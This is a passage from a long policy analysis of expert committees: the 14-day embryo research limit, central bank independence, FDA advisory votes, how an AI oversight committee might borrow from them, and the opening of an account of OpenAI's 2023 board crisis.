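Calls to extend the limit began almost as soon as scientists could reach it, but at first they made little progress. A workshop at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, found no particular reason to expect rapid results from longer experiments. The Council's former chair thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a clearer scientific case, according to Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. Warnock, who died in 2019, told an interviewer in PET's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule* that she would not want the protection changed "for anything". She thought it was better to regulate the field too much than too little.

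In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work, without setting a new limit. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss such research with the public, and said that a country with broad public support could consider individual projects. This changed no country's law, but scientists in countries without a legal limit lost the clearest international rule against going further.

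The HFEA followed in November 2024, when its members agreed by "a clear majority" to recommend a limit of 28 days (HFEA, *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024*, 2024). Researchers would have to justify any time beyond day 14 and request no more than each project needed. Members hoped that research between days 14 and 28 would improve understanding of miscarriage and of conditions that begin in that period. They noted that after day 28 scientists can instead study tissue from miscarriages and abortions. The Dutch government's health advisers had already recommended 28 days in 2023, and Sweden and Norway were considering it.

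The government did not act on this. In June 2026 a minister, Judith Blake, told the House of Lords that the parliamentary session was too full for any reform of the Act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. On 8 December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its own review, based partly on a summit of about 110 citizens, and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The two extra days would give scientists more scope to study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

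McLaren looked for a change in the embryo that might matter morally, whereas the HFEA and the Nuffield Council based their proposals largely on what scientists need to see. Greely openly defends this approach, proposing a limit of four or five weeks because other embryos of that age are so hard to obtain. Smajdor objects that the people promising benefits are the scientists who stand to gain most, and that they made similar promises about embryonic stem cells. Cavaliere adds that the limit was valuable because it was a compromise between people who disagreed. Opponents of embryo research might reasonably feel cheated if the limit lasted only until scientists could reach it. But Warnock's committee chose 14 days in light of the science and public opinion of its day, and a later Parliament may reconsider the limit.

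Scientists can now study early development without using embryos, by growing human stem cells into structures that imitate an early embryo. The Act does not cover these structures, but British researchers have followed a voluntary code for this work since 2024. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) discusses an ethical framework that the biologist Naomi Moris and her colleagues have proposed. France may address the subject when it next revises its bioethics law (Willows, 2026, *Embryo research and stem cells in France*).

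The Nuffield Council on Bioethics advises against treating these embryo models as embryos in law, though that would be simple, because a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants Parliament to define the models separately and ban placing them in a womb. If the models come to resemble real embryos closely enough, scientists could use them to study the third and fourth weeks of development without breaking the 14-day limit.

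## Central bank committees and the control of inflation

Central bank committees make decisions themselves, while most of the bodies described so far could only advise, and even the HFEA cannot change the limit it enforces. When the US Federal Reserve's committee votes to raise interest rates, the new rate usually applies from the next day, and neither the president nor Congress has to agree. Because money is not a new technology, however, central banks are not an example of a committee steering one.

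A central bank issues a country's money and acts as banker to the commercial banks. One of its main tasks is to control inflation, the general rise in prices. The Federal Reserve does this in the United States through its Federal Open Market Committee, and the Bank of England does it in Britain through its Monetary Policy Committee.

| | Federal Open Market Committee | Monetary Policy Committee |
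|---|---|---|
| Voters | 12: seven governors, the head of the New York regional bank, and four of the other eleven regional heads in rotation | 9: the Bank's governor, three deputies, its chief economist and four outsiders |
| Who chooses them | The US president and Senate choose the governors; the regional banks choose their own heads, with the governors' approval | The government chooses the governor, deputies and outsiders; the Bank chooses its chief economist |
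| Terms | 14 years for governors, 4 for the chair, 5 for regional heads | 8 years for the governor, 5 for deputies, 3 for outsiders |
| Publication | Named votes at once, minutes after three weeks | Named votes and minutes at once |

Each committee controls a short-term interest rate. Commercial banks keep accounts at the central bank, which pays them interest at a rate tied to the committee's decision. A bank that can earn 4 per cent there without risk has little reason to lend for less, so when the committee raises its rate, mortgages and business loans soon cost more. People then borrow and spend less, and firms find it harder to raise prices.

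Economists distinguish between a central bank's freedom to choose its goal and its freedom to choose the means. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) called these goal independence and instrument independence. The British committee has only instrument independence. The finance minister, known as the chancellor of the exchequer, sets the inflation target, and the Bank's governor must explain in a public letter when inflation misses the target, now 2 per cent, by more than one percentage point. The American committee has more freedom. Congress told it in 1977 to pursue stable prices and maximum employment but set no number for either, and the committee chose its own 2 per cent inflation target in 2012.

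The British Treasury also kept the power, under the Bank of England Act 1998, to direct the Bank on interest rates if the public interest requires it in "extreme economic circumstances". Such an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power, probably because it would have to do so in public and explain itself to investors. An American president has no such power and can influence the committee only by persuading, appointing or dismissing its members.

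### Did committees end high inflation?

The Federal Open Market Committee already had its main powers in the 1970s, when American inflation rose out of control. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) uses White House tapes to show Nixon urging Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, to keep credit cheap before the 1972 election. In a lecture in September 1979, after leaving office, Burns said that the Federal Reserve had the power to stop the inflation but that political currents kept it from doing so.

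Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. In September the governors voted only four to three to raise the discount rate, and traders concluded that the Federal Reserve would not go much further. On Saturday 6 October Volcker called an unscheduled meeting of the full Federal Open Market Committee. The members agreed unanimously to limit the reserves available to banks and to let interest rates rise as far as the limit required, so nobody had to vote for any particular rate. Short-term rates approached 20 per cent. Inflation fell from nearly 15 per cent in early 1980 to under 4 per cent at the end of 1983, but unemployment reached 10.8 per cent during that period.

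Margaret Thatcher's government did something similar in Britain, though it is hard to imagine an American president choosing those interest rates himself. The chancellor still set British rates, and inflation fell from over 20 per cent in 1980 to about 5 per cent in 1983 while unemployment passed three million. An independent committee was therefore not always necessary to stop inflation, and the Burns years showed that having one was not enough. In both countries, a determined leader took office when voters were already tired of rising prices. The American committee's independence mattered mostly because it let Volcker continue through a deep recession.

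Alesina and Summers (1993) later studied more countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They scored the legal independence of 16 rich countries' central banks and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to worsen either.

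*Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (Posen, 1993) argues that a country gets low inflation when powerful groups want it, above all its banks and other financial firms, and that the same groups press for an independent central bank and defend it. Germans, for example, had lived through the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have kept prices stable under almost any arrangement. But the Western Allies, not German voters, set up West Germany's first central bank in 1948, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer disliked its independence. Public opinion better explains why that independence lasted. When Adenauer attacked a rise in interest rates in 1956, much of the public sided with the bank.

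A sudden change of law offers a better test than a comparison of countries. In May 1997 the new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Bond prices soon implied that investors expected inflation over the next ten years to be roughly half a percentage point lower than they had before. Posen's argument cannot easily explain the fall, because the British had not come to dislike inflation more in those few days. But inflation was already below 3 per cent, after chancellors had spent more than four years setting rates to meet a published target.

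In Turkey, by contrast, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its interest rate from 19 to 14 per cent in late 2021 while inflation was rising, and by October 2022 official inflation was above 85 per cent. Energy prices rose almost everywhere in those years, but few countries had inflation that high. This fits an earlier finding. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that in developing countries the wording of the law was a poor guide to inflation, but that inflation was higher where governors were often replaced. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal, so the cause may run both ways. Still, independence probably does lower inflation, though by less than the first comparisons suggested.

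### Groups, individuals and chairs

Governments could give this power to one person instead of a committee, as New Zealand did for almost thirty years from 1989. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan tested the difference on Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). The students managed a simulated economy that began with unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent. At a random point in the first ten of twenty periods, demand rose or fell. The students had to notice the change through random noise and adjust the interest rate. They lost points for each percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target. To discourage guessing, they also lost points each time they changed the rate.

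Each student played alone and in a group of five. The groups decided some rounds by majority and others unanimously. They scored about 3.5 per cent higher than individuals. Blinder and Morgan had expected groups to be slower, but the groups needed no more data than individuals before acting, even when they had to be unanimous. A second experiment, in which students guessed when the mix of coloured balls in an electronic urn had changed, gave almost the same results.

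Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) ran a similar game for the Bank of England in *Committees Versus Individuals*, and their committees of five also did better than individuals. Part of the gain came from outvoting bad players, and part apparently from members learning from each other's choices. These results are modest but encouraging for small committees, though the students all wanted the same thing and knew the exact targets, and nobody could dismiss them.

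In a later experiment with groups of four and eight, Blinder and Morgan (2008) found that groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one. Real central banks do have leaders, and the American ones have been hard to oppose. For *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997, all chaired by Alan Greenspan. Members voiced disagreement with his proposed rate about 30 per cent of the time but voted against it far less often. In Britain, by contrast, the committee outvoted the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, by five to four in August 2005 to cut rates. He stayed in office and was later outvoted again.

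For decades the Federal Reserve's governors mostly voted with the chair, but this may be changing. According to Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, the norm has broken down since 2024. Michelle Bowman dissented that year, the first governor to do so since 2005, and others have dissented since. Chairs can still influence the committee through its agenda. Kevin Warsh, who took over in May 2026, announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would discuss strategy without a vote on rates, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028 (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

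### When the whole committee is wrong

Prices began to rise quickly in 2021, after the pandemic disrupted supplies. Both committees expected the inflation to be temporary and kept interest rates near zero. The British committee began raising rates in December 2021, when inflation was already about 5 per cent, and the American one in March 2022, when inflation there was almost 8 per cent. Inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States and 11.1 per cent in Britain. Rugaber and Cappelletti (2026) report in *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* that Federal Reserve officials have acknowledged they waited too long.

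The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his 2024 report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England*, he found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. Some of the Bank's software was out of date, and its main economic model had serious weaknesses that staff worked around by hand. He recommended that the committee rely less on a single central forecast and publish alternative scenarios, showing what it would do if the economy behaved differently from the forecast.

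In the laboratory, groups did better partly because their members made different mistakes. Nine economists who start from the same staff forecast are likely to make the same mistake. A House of Lords committee raised this concern in 2023, criticising a lack of diversity of views at the Bank. The outsiders on the British committee are supposed to prevent such shared mistakes, but they did not in 2021.

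Ministers would probably have done no better, since they take the blame when mortgages become more expensive. Both committees eventually raised rates above 5 per cent, and British inflation was back at 2 per cent by May 2024, though falling energy prices helped. The members found out within about a year that they had been wrong, and could correct the mistake.

### Why politicians can hand this decision over

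Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should delegate a decision to people whom voters cannot remove. Elected politicians should be able to state the goal clearly, and the public should have fairly settled views about it. The appointed body's tools should be known to work, and it should not have to make big choices about values or who gains and loses. The decision should also involve a commitment problem, meaning that politicians who promise restraint will be tempted to break the promise.

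Inflation fits this description unusually well. A government can cut rates before an election and enjoy the boom, while the higher prices come later. The goal is a single number that a separate statistics office publishes every month. The Bank of England estimates that a change in rates has most of its effect on inflation within about two years, well inside a member's term. People who borrow in pounds can't easily avoid a rate rise, because it raises every lender's costs. The public also has to care enough about stable prices to object if a government interferes, as Germans did in 1956.

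The fit is not perfect, since higher interest rates hurt borrowers, help savers and can put people out of work. But most voters accept the goal of controlling inflation, and most of these effects reverse when rates fall. Blinder proposed in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that Congress could delegate other technical matters, such as the details of tax policy, in the same way, while keeping the value judgements for itself. Almost thirty years later it has not done so for taxes, perhaps because legislators give up power only where they have seen themselves misuse it.

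### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

A president who cannot change the committee's vote can try to replace its members. President Donald Trump had long demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. A housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor only "for cause", and no president had tried to do so in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. Cook sued, and lower courts let her stay in office.

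On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could remain a governor while the case continued. The majority held that the president had to tell a governor what the evidence against her was and give her a chance to answer it. It also said that "cause" must be something substantial. Otherwise any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. The justices did not decide whether the accusations against Cook were true or serious enough to count as cause.

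The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. The Federal Reserve is now the only exception to this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority justified the exception on historical grounds, since the First and Second Banks of the United States had also been largely free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Of the four dissenters in that case, only Clarence Thomas was ready to strike down the governors' protection, and he would have preferred not to rule on the question. The others mainly objected that the Court was deciding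 too much too soon.

The case has not ended. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to give Cook the hearing the Court had required. Its three members were his chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and the head of another agency, whom he had also appointed. Cook refused in November to appear, and her lawyer called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The administration set the hearing for 14 December and threatened to go ahead without her. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause.

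Trump wrote in December 2025 that anyone who disagreed with him would never chair the Federal Reserve. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, and the Senate confirmed Warsh, Trump's nominee, on 13 May. Prosecutors had dropped an investigation of Powell in April, and he said he would stay on for a time as an ordinary governor. Critics expected Warsh to cut rates, but in September the committee voted twelve to none to raise them for the first time in three years, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent (Rogers (2026), in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). Trump backed Warsh after the increase, according to a report the next day (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike*).

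Warsh could not have cut rates alone. At the April meeting, before he arrived, three members had objected even to wording that suggested a cut might come next, and many observers took this as a warning to him. But inflation was 3.7 per cent and the economy was growing strongly, so he may have wanted the rise himself. In October the committee voted ten to two to leave rates unchanged. Cook was one of the two and wanted another rise, her first dissent in four years on the board (Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The threat of dismissal evidently did not make her vote as the president wanted, though an official with less legal protection might have behaved differently.

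### What an AI committee could copy

People who propose central banks as a model for AI usually copy their structure, as Lumiere's draft law does with its fourteen-year terms. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) suggest a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. But the Financial Stability Board agrees on standards that take effect only when national authorities adopt them, and it does not set an interest rate as a central bank does.

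An AI committee would not have one number to aim for. Governments want AI to be safe, but they also want it to be useful, cheap, fair and ahead of their rivals' systems, and no monthly figure combines these goals. The committee would also get poor feedback on its decisions. If it approved a dangerous model, it might learn of its mistake only after the model had helped someone cause a disaster. If it refused a model and nothing happened, it could not tell whether the refusal had been necessary. Central bankers made a serious error in 2021 and recovered within three years, but such a recovery may not be possible with a technology that can cause irreversible harm.

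Such a committee also has no tool as hard to escape as an interest rate. A licensing requirement for releasing models binds only companies within its jurisdiction, and anyone can run a model whose developer has put it online for download. Controls on the advanced chips needed for training might be harder to escape, since few firms make them, but several governments would have to agree. Many decisions about AI also concern jobs, speech or war, which Tucker's principles would leave to elected politicians.

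A narrower task would avoid some of these problems. Legislators could decide how much help with making a biological weapon is too much, for example, and let a committee judge whether a given model exceeds that limit. The committee would choose the tests but leave the value judgment to legislators, much as the Bank of England chooses the interest rate but not the inflation target. Developers could still learn to pass a known test, whereas a shop cannot easily hide a price rise from the statistics office.

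The other features are easier to provide. A law can give members long terms and a secure budget, and require them to publish their votes with reasons. A company can do the same in the charter of its own safety board. The law can also bring in outsiders who do their own analysis, so that the whole committee does not depend on one set of tests, which the developer may have supplied.

The two rulings support Sunstein's doubt that Congress could protect the members of an AI commission from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for precedents from the country's founding when it considers other officials, and an AI regulator has no obvious precedent from that period. Giving the Federal Reserve the job of regulating AI might not work either. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise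 while its governors are protected from dismissal.

Britain's Parliament faces no such obstacle. It could protect the members of an AI committee from dismissal and still give ministers an override modelled on the one in the Bank of England Act. A minister who wanted to release a model the committee had refused would then have to say so publicly and win a vote within 28 days. For AI, though, the vote would have to come before the order took effect, because a government can reverse an interest rate change after a month but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

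## How often governments follow their expert committees

Famous committees may not be typical. A much larger sample comes from the FDA, the American drug regulator, which has asked outside experts to vote on hundreds of medical products and then made its own decision on each.

The FDA doesn't have to consult anyone about a product, and usually doesn't. It tends to call a committee when a drug is of a new kind or the decision is hard. Its staff write the questions and publish their own analysis before the meeting. At the meeting, the company presents its case and members of the public can speak. The committee, about fifteen people who are mostly doctors and scientists, votes in public, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

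### Counting the votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs and other medical products. The FDA went against the committee in 22 per cent of cases. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, of which the agency followed 262, or 88 per cent. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 meetings, and the agency followed the committee in 85 per cent of them.

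The two larger studies seem to contradict each other about whether the FDA or its committees were more cautious. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that in the sample Zhang and colleagues used, the FDA was stricter than its committee in 62 cases and more lenient in 21. In the later sample, it was stricter in 10 cases and more lenient in 26.

Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and her colleagues looked only one year ahead, when 48 new products were still waiting for approval despite a favourable vote. The FDA later approved 29 of them. Daval and colleagues followed their drugs until November 2022. One year after the votes, the FDA had approved 85 per cent of the new drugs that committees supported and held back 88 per cent of those they opposed. By November 2022, those figures were 97 per cent and 67 per cent.

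A committee's vote against a drug is often followed by a delay rather than a final refusal. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Only 8 of the 66 new drugs that committees opposed won approval within a year. Companies could use the delay to collect better evidence, so many of the late approvals did not really overrule the committee.

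### The Alzheimer's drug that the committee rejected

One of the eight was aducanumab, which Biogen had developed to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. It then analysed the complete data and found that patients on the higher dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

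The FDA asked its committee on nervous-system drugs to review aducanumab in November 2020. The agency's clinical reviewers had prepared a document with Biogen that favoured the drug, though an FDA statistician disagreed with them. The FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and the eleventh was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through a procedure called accelerated approval. This procedure allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA used the amount of amyloid in the brain as that measure. At the November meeting an FDA official had told the members that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, so they never voted on whether the drug's effect on amyloid justified approval.

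Three members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He had a personal stake in how the FDA treats its advisers, but the votes and approvals he helped count are public.

The committee's doubts may have mattered more outside the FDA. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted its coverage of drugs of this type. If a drug had only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took aducanumab, and Biogen gave it up in 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. Medicare had reviewed the evidence itself and might have reached the same decision without the committee's vote.

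### Why agreement is not influence

Suppose the FDA follows 78 out of 100 committee votes, and in 70 of those 78 cases it would have made the same decision without a committee.

| | FDA follows the vote | FDA goes against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed anyway | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Would have decided otherwise | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

If the FDA agrees with its committee in 78 of 100 cases but would have made the same decision anyway in 70 of them, the committee has changed 8 decisions. That is about 27 per cent of the 30 cases where the agency was inclined to disagree. If the FDA would have agreed anyway in only 40 cases, the committee has changed 38 decisions. The agreement rate is 78 per cent either way, so it doesn't measure the committee's influence.

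The FDA and its committees would agree on some drugs even if the agency ignored both the vote and the evidence, because both usually favour approval. In the Daval sample, committees supported 71 per cent of new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78 per cent. If the FDA had picked the same number of drugs at random, it would still have matched the committee about 62 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). The actual rate of agreement on new drugs was 88 per cent. The gap shows that the two judgements are connected, but this could be simply because the committees and the FDA read the same trial results.

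Daval and his colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do, or the agency may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. The third is hard to test. Chaudhry and colleagues found that half the voting members were temporary, joining for particular meetings, which would let officials pick sympathetic people. The temporary members' majority view matched the FDA's decision in 88 per cent of meetings and the permanent members' in 81 per cent, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

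The best way to separate a committee's influence from simple agreement would be to record the agency's intention before the committee votes. The staff's published analysis provides partial evidence of that intention. Researchers could find cases where the staff and committee disagreed and check which side the final decision followed. For aducanumab, the clinical reviewers' earlier view predicted the outcome better than the committee's vote did.

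Close votes offer another way to test whether committees influence the FDA. A drug that wins by seven votes to six probably has evidence about as good as one that loses by the same margin, so if the FDA approves many more of the narrow winners, the vote itself must affect its decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its committees' advice more often when the members were divided. Officials might give less weight to a split vote, or the evidence in those cases might just have been harder to interpret.

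### When the staff and their superiors disagree

A committee vote in July 2026 shows why a record of the staff's view may not be enough. In 2023 the FDA had effectively barred specialist pharmacies, on safety grounds, from preparing seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics promote for energy, sleep and healing. The agency asked the committee whether the pharmacies should be allowed to prepare them.

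Before an FDA advisory committee met to consider seven peptides, agency staff wrote that the criteria weighed against one of them, BPC-157. They had found only one trial of it for the bowel disease in question, a study of 46 people who received it as an enema, reported in a conference summary. They had found no human studies of another, KPV. The committee supported both, BPC-157 by eight votes to six with one abstention (Semuels, 2026, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*). Over two days it narrowly backed six of the seven, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026).

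To measure a committee's influence, researchers need to know the earlier view of whoever has the final say. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, had already said he wanted easier access to peptides. Many of the voting members worked for or advised companies that could profit from them, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. If the FDA now allows these peptides, the committee will seem to have changed the agency's position, though the vote may have given Kennedy a reason to do what he already wanted.

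### What governments want from experts

The political scientist Christina Boswell explains in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) why a government might consult experts without wanting to learn anything. She studied how officials in Britain, Germany and the European Commission used research on immigration, and distinguished three uses. Officials may want knowledge to solve a problem. They may want it to support a position they already hold, as the Air Force's Trevor Gardner did when he picked supporters of missiles for von Neumann's committee. Or they may want the authority they gain from consulting experts, whatever the experts conclude.

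Only the first use requires the advice to change anything. Boswell suggests telling the uses apart by looking at how an organisation treats the research it pays for. Officials who want to solve a problem should care about the content and pass it to policymakers, while those who mainly want authority may advertise the research and barely read it.

The FDA probably has several of these motives at once. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said in KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that the agency's scientists find outside opinions extremely useful before they decide. The agency also cites favourable votes in public, as it did when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes that the FDA avoids calling committees back before controversial reversals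 in order to protect its reputation. Daval and colleagues found that it rarely calls them back, but their figures can't show why.

### Choosing the members and the question

A government can usually get the answer it wants from a committee without pressuring anyone. Stine Hesstvedt and Johan Christensen's research on Norwegian expert commissions points to control through the choice of members, the mandate, and the secretariat that organises the work and often drafts the report. In Sweden, Carl Dahlström, Erik Lundberg and Kira Pronin describe a shift since 1990 away from commissions with politicians from several parties and towards inquiries led by one appointed investigator. This shift makes an inquiry's conclusions easier for ministers to predict.

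A committee's mandate can matter as much as its membership. The aducanumab committee answered the question it was given, and the FDA then relied on an argument that the question didn't cover. Daval and colleagues note that the wording of FDA questions varies a good deal. For two cancer drugs, for instance, the agency asked whether approval should wait for the results of further trials. The members said yes, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

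American law tries to limit this kind of control. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to have a fair balance of views and, with some exceptions, to meet in public. Officials have recently tried to avoid both rules. In 2025 the energy secretary chose five researchers who disputed mainstream climate science to write a report in private, and in January 2026 a court ruled that he had broken the law. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the government's main vaccine committee in June 2025 and appointed his own. In March 2026 a judge temporarily blocked the new appointments because they probably violated the balance requirement. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* describes both cases.

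The FDA has also held discussions outside the 1972 law. It convened six "expert panels" between May 2025 and February 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*. One was on hormone treatment for menopause. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, wanted to remove a warning from the label and invited experts who agreed with him. The public could not comment, and the agency published no statements about the panellists' conflicts of interest. It later removed most of the warnings. This would count as advice followed in a simple tally of agreement, though the panel probably ratified a decision Makary had already made.

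### Fewer committees to follow

The FDA began consulting its committees less often well before 2025. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of the FDA's drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The rate at which the agency agreed with its committees stayed high throughout, because it covers only the votes officials ask for. An agency could stop consulting committees about its most contested decisions without lowering that rate.

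The decline then became steeper. The FDA's committees held 41 days of meetings in total in 2024 and 15 in 2025, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. In September 2025 the agency's head of drug regulation, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs. He argued that the meetings took a lot of work and that the FDA now published its rejection letters, which served much the same purpose. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision after the agency has made it, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand.

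Some people who value the committees have doubts about the votes. Califf, quoted by the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, wanted advice about the state of a field instead of "gladiator votes" on individual products. That might produce better discussion, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to see when the agency had ignored its advisers.

The FDA has since sounded more welcoming towards its expert committees. In September 2026 it called them a "cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members (FDA (2026)). The acting commissioner who announced the search has already left. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that another temporary head was taking over. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

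The cuts extend across the federal government, which had about 1,000 advisory committees at the start of 2025. Around 160 closed in the fiscal year ending that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The average since 1997 had been 39 a year, and administrations had usually created slightly more than they closed. This time the administration created six. Almost a third of the closures went against the advice of the agency the committee served.

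The administration closed many committees on science and health. The health department closed 75 of its 273, including the successor to the committee that NIH set up for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. NASA lost 6 of 11 and the National Science Foundation 14 of 52. A White House spokesman told *Nature*, which analyzed the closures, that the old committees were redundant and had done little to inform policy. Some probably were redundant, and former officials agree that agencies should review their committees from time to time. But the administration has not explained how it decided which ones to close.

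Congress created more than 580 of the committees, and agencies cannot close many of these on their own. But agencies can leave the seats empty, as happened to the biosecurity board. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of about a dozen committees on the day Trump returned to office, and most of those committees still had no members that autumn.

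## Boards and trusts inside AI companies

Officials can ignore an advisory committee or leave its seats empty, but a company's managers can't do the same to their board of directors, because the board can dismiss them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seemed to have an especially strong board. The company began as a non-profit in 2015, and when it set up a commercial arm to raise money in 2019, the non-profit's directors kept control. Investors had no vote, and most of the directors were independent and owned no shares. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days it agreed to take him back.

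### Five days in November

Altman was one of the board's six members. The others were Greg Brockman, the company's president, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three outsiders: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders voted to remove Altman and also removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

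The directors expected Brockman to stay as president, but he quit the same day. Three more people soon followed, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend its executives and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Murati wanted him back too, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

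Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff eventually did. One of them was Sutskever, who wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

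The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The old board got Altman and Brockman to give up their seats, and Altman to accept an inquiry into what had happened.

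### What the directors had against Altman

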